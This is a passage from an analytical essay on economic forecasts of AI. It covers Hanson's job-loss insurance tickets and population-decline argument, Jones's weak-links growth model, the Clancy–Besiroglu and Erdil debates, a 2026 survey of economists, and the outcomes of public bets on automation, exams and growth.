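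The plan starts with a precise definition of the disaster, such as the percentage of people who work or are looking for work falling from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a set date. A seller then splits a share, worth perhaps $100, in a worldwide index fund into two tickets. One ticket turns into the full share if the disaster happens by that date, and the other does if it doesn't happen. The seller takes no risk, because exactly one ticket will pay.

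Workers buy the first kind of ticket. Investors who doubt that machines will take most jobs buy the second kind for a little less than $100, and if they are right, they earn more than from the fund alone. As the date approaches, workers switch to tickets with a later date. If the disaster begins to look likely, the first kind of ticket rises in price, and people who have already lost their jobs can sell theirs early to pay their bills.

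Hanson calculated that a worker who earns $30,000 a year could insure against a 1% annual risk for about $300 a year. At that price the payout is only one year's wage, which would soon run out in an economy that grew at an ordinary pace. It could last much longer in the economy Hanson expects, because someone whose $30,000 fund doubled every year could withdraw $30,000 at the end of each year indefinitely.

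The case for buying insurance hardly depends on the forecast, because insurance against a small risk is cheap, and Hanson thought that most investors considered the risk remote. Under the definition, though, the first ticket might never pay if machines took most jobs over fifteen years instead of ten. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that mass unemployment could also damage society in ways that money doesn't repair. Hanson answered that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance.

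He also wanted to use the ticket prices as a forecast. If the first ticket costs 3% as much as the whole share, he would read that as a 3% chance that machines take most jobs by the date. This overstates the chance if the fund would also become much more valuable in that event. Suppose the chance is 3% but the fund would then be worth ten times as much. The first ticket is worth 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 of an ordinary share, and the whole share is worth 0.30 + 0.97 = 1.27. The ticket therefore costs about 24% as much as the share, eight times the true probability. Prices could still show changes in opinion, but anyone using them to estimate when AI will arrive would first have to correct for the fund's rise in value.

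### A shrinking population

Hanson's most recent argument for a long wait is that a shrinking population would slow innovation. Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* argues that innovators try the easiest and most valuable ideas first, which makes later ones harder to find. A richer world with better tools can search harder, and historically the two effects have roughly balanced, so economic growth has been steady. If fertility stays low, however, the population will fall and the economy will shrink with it. Hanson argued that an economy at half its former peak would produce at most half as many innovations a year.

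A reader objected that innovation would then slow but not stop. Hanson replied with a model by the economist Chad Jones in which new technology depends on the number of people and on existing technology. When the population falls by a steady percentage each year, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero, and consumption per person levels off. Innovation never stops in this model, but the total amount of future innovation is limited.

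Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, from 2023, estimates that amount. Hanson assumed that innovation is proportional to economic output, that the economy grows for another thirty years, and that it then shrinks forever. Suppose it had been doubling every D years and now halves every H years. From the peak onward, it will produce only as much in total as a growing economy would have produced in T years:

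T = D · log₂(1 + H/D)

World output had doubled every 23.9 years on average since 1980. Hanson estimated that the population would halve in about sixty years if average fertility fell to 1.48 children per woman, and he assumed the economy would shrink at the same rate. That gives 43 years' worth of innovation after the peak and 73 in total.

| Economy halves every | Innovation after the peak, in years at the old pace | Total from 2023 | Year a growing economy would get that far |
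|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 28 | 58 | About 2082 |
| 60 years | 43 | 73 | About 2097 |
| 120 years | 62 | 92 | About 2116 |

In the middle case, the world would never get beyond the technology that steady growth would have brought by 2097 unless the economy started growing again. The dates in the last column are not when innovation ends.

Hanson wrote that it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before this limit. In 2023 his earlier median forecast of 2150 was 127 years away. If he chose that date assuming innovation would continue at its usual pace, even the slowest decline in the table leaves too little innovation to reach human-level AI. The middle case falls short by 54 years of innovation at that pace. If the economy returned to its old size and pace in 2400, human-level AI would then arrive around 2450.

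In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that he used to picture a fast-growing world economy and mock science fiction in which technology stood still for centuries. He now expected several centuries of decline, starting in about forty years, with only "off chances" that human-level AI would come first.

The arithmetic is fairly robust. If the economy doubles every 20 years instead of every 23.9, the middle estimate falls only from 73 to 70. If the peak comes thirty years later than Hanson assumed, the estimate rises to 103, still less than 127. The premises are easier to question. One reader thought Hanson had cause and effect largely backwards, because innovation had made population growth possible. The reader also thought better institutions could support more innovation even with a much smaller population.

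AI research also doesn't have to shrink along with the economy. If total output halved but AI's share of research spending rose from 5% to 20%, and research spending stayed the same proportion of output, funding for AI research would double. The number of able researchers might still limit it, but AI well short of human level can do some of their work. If machines take over one kind of work after another, as Hanson had always expected, each advance makes up for some of the missing people. The population argument mostly assumes instead that AI either replaces people in time or does not, which is an odd assumption for him to make.

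The argument also matters only if human-level AI would otherwise arrive after the population peaks. The researchers' date of 2047 and the LEAP panel's date of 2050 both fall before the peak Hanson expects, so someone who accepts either date has no reason to change the forecast because of a shrinking population. Population decline can lengthen a wait of one century to several, but the initial forecast of a century needs separate support.

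Hanson warned that policies meant to slow AI down would make it harder to achieve human-level AI before the decline. A ten-year pause could postpone AI by centuries if it would otherwise arrive just before the decline, but would postpone it by only about ten years if it would otherwise arrive in the 2030s.

### Hanson's view in 2026

By the time Hanson spoke to Nielsen, decline had become central to his outlook. He said he had come to fear, and perhaps even expect, that the future he described in *The Age of Em* would arrive later than he had hoped. He blamed falling fertility on weaker selection among cultures. The world once had hundreds of thousands of small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to die out, but it now has a few very large ones that face little such pressure. He thought insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Haredi Jews, might replace today's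 civilisation within a few centuries, and that several cycles of growth and decline could follow before anyone found a solution.

His opinion of the AI boom had hardly changed. He told Nielsen that bursts of excitement about AI had come roughly every thirty years for more than a century, and said, "I actually think this is not the last one". He remained sceptical of a sudden takeover by a single system, and still gave ems a "substantial chance" of being the first human-level AI. But he also said that any boom could be the last, so he again recommended insurance against losing jobs to robots.

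Hanson's most recent published median appears to be 2150. His later statements suggest a wider spread of dates, with some chance of human-level AI before the decline and a long gap before the next opportunity. If he thinks human-level AI before the decline is less likely than not, as "off chances" implies, his median should now be centuries later than 2150.

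## Economists who expect capable AI but slow economic change, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the economists making the main case for delay have accepted that AI may become very capable within a decade or two, long before Hanson's date of 2150, but they think the economy will take much longer to change. This is nearly the reverse of Hanson's forecast, in which human-level AI arrives late and the economy then doubles every few months.

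Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose population model Hanson had used, makes this case most fully. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version, he adds that in ten years AI might do almost everything that very capable people now do on a computer. He still expects growth to speed up only gradually.

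The older position persists. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, names the economist William Nordhaus as someone who thinks transformative AI might be more than a century away. Erdil himself expected AI to take over all remote work in about 20 years and thought growth could then become explosive.

### Why one slow task matters

Jones explains the delay with *weak links*, tasks that remain slow or costly and so limit total output however cheap other tasks become. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but an economist still has to decide which matrix to invert.

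Suppose a firm that inspects houses needs ten hours of labour for each one, five for the visit and five for the report. If AI writes the reports for free and the report writers learn to do visits, the same staff can inspect at most twice as many houses, because each visit still takes five hours. If the report writers don't retrain, the firm inspects no more houses than before. If AI takes over nine of the ten hours, output can rise at most tenfold.

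A whole economy is more flexible than this firm, because people can buy more of whatever has become cheap. Economists measure the flexibility with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as the firm does. At σ = 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task could make total output unlimited. Jones assumes a value between 0 and 1. If tasks that make up a share s of the economy become free and unlimited, and the supply of all other tasks stays the same, output is multiplied by:

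(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5, the value in Jones's simplest example, this becomes 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of American output. In slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, Jones concluded that an infinite amount of software would therefore make the country just 2% richer.

The result for office work depends heavily on σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor, reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. Output would double if σ were 0.5. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2, so Jones may have assumed that inputs are harder to substitute for one another in this case.

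The formula also leaves out retraining. If everyone whose work becomes free moves to the remaining tasks, output grows by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). The table shows how large output could become, as a multiple of its original size.

| Work that becomes free | σ = 0.2, nobody changes jobs | σ = 0, everyone retrains | σ = 0.5, everyone retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 4 | 16 |
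| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

In every column, going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by as much as going from 0% to 90%, so most of the gain comes at the end. Once machines do every task, labour no longer limits output, and growth depends on energy, land and how fast factories can make more machines. That is close to the economy Hanson modelled in 1998.

Weak links limit how much richer automation can make people, but not how quickly it does so. A tenfold rise in income over fifty years means growth of 4.7% a year, while the same rise over ten years means 26%. Economists who forecast slow growth therefore have to assume slow automation as well as weak links.

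### An explosion that takes decades

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to estimate the speed of automation from American data since 1950. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Automation raises productivity mainly because it moves tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. They calculated that if businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

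They then simulated the future with a model in which automation helps researchers find ideas, and new ideas make more automation possible. If AI continues the historical pattern, this feedback raises growth from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In a second simulation, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth then accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible but shows that growth in the model never becomes steady. In his slides, Jones wrote that growth could "indeed explode — but slowly!" Even in the second simulation, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links.

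The estimates are still rough. Nobody has a yearly record of which tasks businesses automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to reconstruct one, a step they call "heroic". The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave the machines' lead as at least five percentage points a year, but by late March the estimate had fallen to three. The two simulations also assume that AI will spread at a pace taken from past industries, an assumption they can't test.

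Jones takes seriously the even more cautious possibility that AI could transform daily life without visibly changing the growth rate. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet came into use. Perhaps each of these inventions only kept growth from slowing as older ideas ran out, and AI may do the same.

According to a note in the Chinese translation of his essay, *AI与我们的经济未来*, Anthropic approached Jones about a job after the essay reached the proof stage. He took leave from Stanford and began paid work at the company on 30 June 2026, so he made the argument before he had a financial interest in an AI company. His argument is far less dramatic than the forecasts of Anthropic's chief executive. Jones also co-leads a Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist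 Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*.

### Clancy and Besiroglu on explosive growth

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had argued over weak links three years earlier, in *The Great Inflection* (June 2023). They assumed that AI could do most or all of the tasks people do, and asked whether growth would then become explosive, meaning at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least ten years. For American income per person, that is about 20% a year, or ninety years of ordinary progress in a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%.

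Besiroglu's best argument came from standard growth theory. More people have more ideas, and each idea can make everyone more productive, so a growing population can make growth accelerate. But human populations can grow by only a few percent a year, while the number of AI workers can grow as fast as people are willing to invest in the chips they run on. Electricity and computers never had this effect because they couldn't fully replace a worker.

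Clancy answered with a simple model of invention. Inventors have to complete many tasks to produce 2% growth, and each task takes 1% more hours every year because the easy ideas have already been found. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the inventors who used to do them have just enough time to cover the extra hours the remaining tasks need, and growth stays at 2%. This would explain how a century of automation left growth unchanged. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task.

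Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth probably needed one or the other, and expected AI to provide it. Earlier inventions had each automated a small part of production and required costly changes around it, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. He thought output could rise 10- to 100-fold even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. In the table, output rises 16-fold in the most flexible case but only fourfold with fixed proportions. His claim therefore depends on how well automated tasks can substitute for those that still need people, which neither man measured.

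Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". For example, crops need time to grow, drug companies have to run clinical trials, many professions require a licence, and people pay to see human musicians. He thought no single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but that together they might. He added that where AI succeeds completely, an industry's products will become cheap and the industry will shrink as a share of the economy, leaving the slow industries to determine overall growth.

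By the end, Besiroglu considered anything from 25 to 75% a reasonable probability. Clancy still doubted that economists could learn much from models about a world so far outside past experience. That doubt weakens confident forecasts of an explosion, but it also weakens his own estimate, which relies on the long record of 2% growth from that same past. He proposed meeting again once income per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six at 20%.

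### Erdil's twenty years

Erdil agreed with Besiroglu about where AI was heading but expected progress to be slower. He first asked how much revenue AI would generate if it did all the work that people can do remotely. Such jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, by his estimate, roughly $20 trillion worldwide. He then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. At a constant growth rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had risen by about the same amount every quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion.

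Erdil chose a path between a constant growth rate and linear growth, with the rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take seven years at a constant rate, 26 years if the rate falls by 30% with each doubling, and 127 years if it halves each time, as it does in linear growth. Erdil's precedent for a slowdown was internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and whose growth slowed tenfold after the dotcom boom.

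Chip sales are an imperfect gauge of automation. They reflect spending on AI, which can be large before AI replaces any workers. Like Hanson's AI income share, they can also understate automation if AI's work becomes cheap.

Erdil also expected AI to become slower and more expensive when it had to act on its own, keep track of a lot of context, or combine text with images and sound. He relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that the tasks evolution has made easy for people are the hardest for machines. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but Erdil estimated that they were less than ten times faster at the online research AI agents could do in 2025. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on more human tasks.

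He therefore assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaced. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and companies spend $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years the world's AI chips will have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. In 2024, companies spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips.

Erdil gave AI a 50% chance of automating all remote work within about 20 years, and a 30% chance within ten. He thought AI was unlikely to automate its own research first and then improve rapidly, because research requires both ideas and computing power for experiments. He gave about a 10% chance that at some point in the next decade, AI software would improve ten times faster for at least a few months without a large increase in chips. He expected rapid growth to begin only after AI had taken over much of the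 economy. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for American growth above 5% is 2055 to 2060, about ten to fifteen years after his date for the automation of remote work.

### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Clancy and Jones might be unusual among economists. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this by surveying a larger group between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

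They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists on average gave this scenario a 14% chance, and they gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario in which AI completes five-day programming jobs. Yet the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Other institutions' forecasts for the late 2020s are mostly around 2%.

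| Group | Growth in 2045–2049 | Growth in 2045–2049 after rapid AI progress | 80% range after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' forecast for the rapid scenario as growth of around 4%, close to the American average from 1951 to 1973. The extra percentage point of growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than economists otherwise expect. In the same scenario, economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI accounting for about ten million of the lost jobs.

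The economists gave written reasons why such capable AI would add so little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists in its summary the decades businesses took to benefit from electricity and personal computers, the years needed to build power plants and data centres, and the effects of ageing populations and trade wars. Several economists pointed out that no developed economy had ever sustained growth above 10%.

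In the survey, differences over what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for about 16% of the total variation in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, while differences over which level AI would reach accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Hanson and his critics had mostly argued about when AI would arrive, but these economists would still disagree about growth even if they knew the date.

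Only about 3% of the experts whom the team contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, though the team adjusted for this. The survey page prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have pulled answers towards those rates. Some respondents seem not to have accepted the rapid scenario as written. Most commonly, they assumed that robots would improve more slowly than the scenario said, which restored a weak link that it had removed.

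### Whether AI can remove the weak links itself

The main objection centers on that assumption about robots. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links. If AI can do research, it can look for ways to automate whatever limits output, and if it can design and build robots, it can automate physical work too. The scarcest tasks also pay the most, so investors have a strong incentive to apply AI to them. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation.

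Clancy had answered this in 2023. He said that bottlenecks have always been profitable to remove, and that as wages rose over the past century, businesses spent far more on research and automated many jobs, yet growth didn't speed up. This is good evidence about machines that each do a few tasks, but much weaker evidence about a machine that can do any task, because no earlier invention could work on removing its own bottlenecks.

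Jones and Tonetti have a better answer, because their model already lets automation speed up research. Research has its own weak links. However quickly an AI thinks of a drug, the people testing it have to wait to see whether patients recover. Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Besiroglu suggested that a richer world could save time by running many experiments at once, such as launching dozens of rocket designs together instead of one a year, and by replacing other tests with simulations. Clancy replied that nobody knows how much time this would save.

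Jones's example of a weak link that is slow to automate is driving. Self-driving cars had been in development for more than twenty years since the US defence agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005. If most physical tasks take that long to automate, the slow forecasts are reasonable even if AI masters office work soon. But if one general system can learn most of those tasks within a few years, Jones's model implies very fast growth. He accepts that growth could exceed 5% a year once machines have removed nearly all the weak links. The economists' case therefore depends on how long the hardest tasks will take to automate, which can't be determined from the past century's growth statistics.

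Some economists avoid predicting what AI will be able to do by counting only tasks it can already help with. According to Karger and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu used this method to estimate that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that such forecasts go out of date when the technology changes. In 2013, for example, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that programmers would have to plan for every contingency in a job before a computer could do it. AI that learns from data has since overturned that assumption.

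Weak links may delay AI's benefits without delaying its dangers. Jones points out that damage to a single link can cause large losses, so an AI that excels only at programming might add little to output and still help a criminal attack the financial system. So although Hanson's late date for human-level AI was supposed to justify putting off safety work, a forecast of slow growth does not. In his slides, Jones wrote that spending a third of 1% of American output, or about $100 billion, on AI safety is easy to justify.

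## How the bets and economic predictions came out

Most of Hanson's forecasts are too far ahead to check, but some had a deadline. In late 2014, many commentators expected computers to start taking jobs much faster, and Elon Musk warned that AI could do something seriously dangerous within ten years at most. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) reasoned that software able to take over many more jobs would greatly increase demand for software and the computers it runs on. He offered long odds against such an increase showing up in American statistics by 2025.

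| What would have to happen by 2025 | Hanson's odds against | Level he cited | Latest official figure before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics hardware exceeds 5% of the US economy | 20 to 1 | 1.56% in 2012 | About 1.0% in 2024 |
| Labour's share of income falls below 40% | 12 to 1 | 58% | About 55% in late 2024 |
| Computing and engineering exceed 15% of degrees | 8 to 1 | 7.9% in 2010 | 12.4% in 2021–22 |
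| More than 200,000 computing graduates a year | 10 to 1 | 43,000 in 2010 | 112,720 in 2022–23 |

Hanson found few takers. A Twitter user accepted the hardware bet for $50, and the blogger Chris Hallquist put $100 against Hanson's $1,200 on labour's share. The post mentions no takers for the bets on degrees. On 1 January 2025 Hanson added a note that he had won "the bet" but could not find Hallquist. He didn't say which bet he meant, but the one on labour's share was the only one he had recorded with Hallquist.

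The official figures support him on all four. American makers of computers and electronics added $231 billion to output in 2014 and $300 billion in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Table Data* (2025). GDP was $17.6 trillion in 2014, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), and about $29.2 trillion in 2024. Hardware's share of GDP therefore fell from 1.3% to 1.0% while the AI boom was beginning.

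Labour's share also fell, but it stayed far above 40%. Fortune (2026) reported a share of 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. The index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) was 1.7% higher at the end of 2024 than in that quarter, which implies a share of about 55% at Hanson's deadline. The share has kept falling since, reaching 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information (2026). Hanson had expected a further fall, for reasons that had little to do with automation.

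The bets on degrees were closer. The US government's education statistics office (NCES 2023) counted 108,503 bachelor's degrees in computing and 141,422 in engineering in 2021–22, together 12.4% of all bachelor's degrees. That is more than halfway from Hanson's starting figure of 7.9% to his limit of 15%, but the share had been rising by only about 0.4 percentage points a year, too slowly to reach 15% in time. The National Student Clearinghouse counted 112,720 computing graduates the following year, well short of 200,000.

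### What the wins are worth

Hanson's argument was about how much hardware people would buy, but his statistic measures how much the United States produces. The Bureau of Economic Analysis defines an industry's value added as the incomes earned and costs incurred in production, such as wages and profits. A chip made in Taiwan adds nothing to that figure, even if it goes into a data centre in Texas. Hanson knew his measures were imperfect and said he would rather have bet on software demand and on world statistics, which he had trouble finding.

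Leaving out imports did not decide the bet, however. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, found that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the companies that build most AI infrastructure, had capital spending of $226 billion in 2024, or 0.8% of American GDP, up from 0.6% in 2022. Adding all of it to the domestic hardware figure would still give less than 2%. This calculation favors Hanson's opponents, because it counts spending on things other than hardware. The five companies also build warehouses and offices, and buildings and power equipment make up about a third of the cost of an AI campus, according to Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*.

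Most of the boom came after the deadline. Wachter and Wachter report spending of $381 billion in 2025 and a forecast of $755 billion for 2026. About 92% of the companies' spending above their 2022 level from 2024 to 2026 falls in 2025 and 2026. If domestic hardware stays near 1% of GDP, the same generous calculation gives 3.4% of GDP in 2026 and, on their estimate, 4.4% in 2027. Hanson would take a much bigger risk by offering 20 to 1 again on a measure that included imports.

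Winning a bet at long odds is also weak evidence. Suppose that in 2014 Hanson gave a 3% chance of hardware passing 5% of the economy and an opponent gave 30%. The opponent still thought there was a 70% chance that it wouldn't. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now put 58% on Hanson's view, up from 50%. The result counts against people who expected an upheaval within ten years, as Musk did, but hardly at all against someone who in 2014 expected human-level AI in 2040.

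Some of the measures could also have moved for reasons unrelated to automation, or failed to reflect it. Hanson would have lost $1,200 if weaker unions had caused labour's share to fall to 39%. And AI that writes software well might discourage students from studying computing, so the number of graduates would fall just as automation accelerated.

### Two decades of job automation

Hanson also tested the supposed automation boom directly. With Keller Scholl, then a graduate student at the RAND Corporation's policy school, he collected 1,505 expert reports rating how automated 832 kinds of American jobs were between 1999 and 2019. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson 2019), they tried to predict those ratings from pay, employment, two published measures of how vulnerable jobs were to automation, and 251 other job features.

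Scholl and Hanson found no change in the job features that predict automation. Those features should have changed if a new kind of machine were taking over, since software that reads and writes, for instance, would automate work that assembly-line equipment had not. Pay, employment and the threat measures explained about 15% of the variation in the ratings, while the 25 best job features explained about 55%. The strongest feature was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose pay or workers.

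The average rating also hardly changed in twenty years, but that result is less trustworthy. In *Automation*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson conceded that the experts' standards might have drifted, in which case automation could have increased greatly. For example, an office manager using a spreadsheet in 1999 might have called the job highly automated, and one using far better software in 2019 might have given the same answer. Drift matters less for the finding about job features, because if everyone's standards rose together, the ratings would still show which jobs were more automated than others.

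Other studies reached different conclusions about particular groups. *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (Aaronson and Phelan, 2020) found that automation of low-wage work had sped up after the 2008 financial crisis and reduced employment in routine jobs, while demand grew for jobs dealing with people. Losses and gains like these could easily cancel out in an average over all jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at occupations that writers on automation often describe as doomed and found little sign that job losses had generally accelerated since 1999.

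In May 2025 Hanson added a note to the Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had not changed the results much. Those years include only a short period after ChatGPT's release. The study is good evidence that the automation scare of the 2010s was premature, as Hanson claimed at the time. It has little bearing on the language models that came later.

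### Caplan's exams

Bryan Caplan, the economist who had doubted in 2013 that superintelligence would ever arrive, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, he took the score as a sign that enthusiasts were picking out AI's best work. In January 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett, who also made a similar bet with Hanson about ems, that AI would not soon do much better.

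*AI Bet!* (Caplan 2023) gives the terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A on at least five, and Caplan wins $500 otherwise. Caplan reasoned from a base rate, estimating that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

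About three months later, OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, scored 73 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. That was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He thought at first that the model must have seen his published answers, but friends who knew the field assured him otherwise.

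A second exam, written for a new course, removed most of that doubt. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reported that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class. He had not conceded the bet after the first A, and gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. The bet formally remains open until the AI has taken all six exams.

Caplan admitted that base rates had failed him. One of his readers had already explained why they might. By Caplan's figure, someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint is right at least 95% of the time, but misses every technology that matters. Hanson's appeal to the record of AI booms has the same weakness. Caplan's bet, however, was about exams, which are a narrower test than a job. Another reader pointed out that doing well in school does not necessarily mean having the skills that work requires, and the bet's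 terms don't measure whether anyone would pay for the answers.

### Bets on growth that are still open

Caplan's next AI bet, with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was about the economy. Karnofsky expected AI to change the world economy dramatically but was unsure whether for better or worse. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet is favorable to Karnofsky if he thinks the chance of either outcome occurring is above one in six.

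Output would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years, or by about 21% a year for the last five if growth stayed at 3% until 2039. If AI instead raised growth from 3% to 5% in 2035, output in 2044 would be only a little over twice its 2024 level, and Caplan would win even though AI had greatly changed the economy. The terms don't require AI to be the cause, so Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war halved world output. Caplan decides who has won, and has agreed to count production that official statistics might leave out, such as machines building things in space.

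The largest of these wagers dates from August 2026. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho have put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The agreement, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), measures the rise from the previous peak. If output per person fell from $100,000 to $85,000 in a recession, a return to $100,000 would be a rise of almost 18% but would not count. The agreement includes only humans in the population, in case statisticians ever include AIs.

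At four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. MacAskill's side probably needs to believe the chance is somewhat higher, because the payments are adjusted for inflation but not for wealth, and winnings are worth less to people who have just become much richer. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok sided with Moll but called the disagreement genuine. The bet's growth threshold is higher than any growth rate reached by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation.

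Neither bet can show when human-level AI arrives. If weak links hold back the economy as Jones expects, Caplan and Moll could both win even if AI had been doing most office work for years. Hanson's forecast agrees with theirs for a different reason. He expects growth far above 15% once human-level AI exists, so his forecast depends on it not arriving until after 2033.

### AI's share of income in 2026

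Nobody publishes the AI income share, Hanson's preferred measure, but the revenue of the two leading AI companies gives a rough idea of it. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026), about twelve times as much as a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

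Anthropic's run rate, the yearly revenue it would have if sales continued at their current pace, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November.

For comparison, American workers earn roughly $16 trillion a year. The news site WSWS (2026) reported the journalist Greg Ip's calculation that labour received 51% of American income in early 2026. Wachter and Wachter put the year's GDP at about $31.5 trillion. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so if about half goes to workers, workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion.

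| | Third quarter of 2025, times four | Third quarter of 2026, times four | Latest run rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5.5 billion | $67 billion | $81 billion |
| OpenAI | About $14 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Together | About $19 billion | $107 billion | $131 billion |
| Compared with US labour income | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Compared with world labour income | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

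The world comparison is fairer because both companies sell abroad. Hanson defines his gauge as a share of all income, and $131 billion is only about 0.1% of world income. That sum leaves out Google, the Chinese companies and all other AI sellers, but it includes some revenue from entertainment and companionship that no worker would otherwise have supplied.

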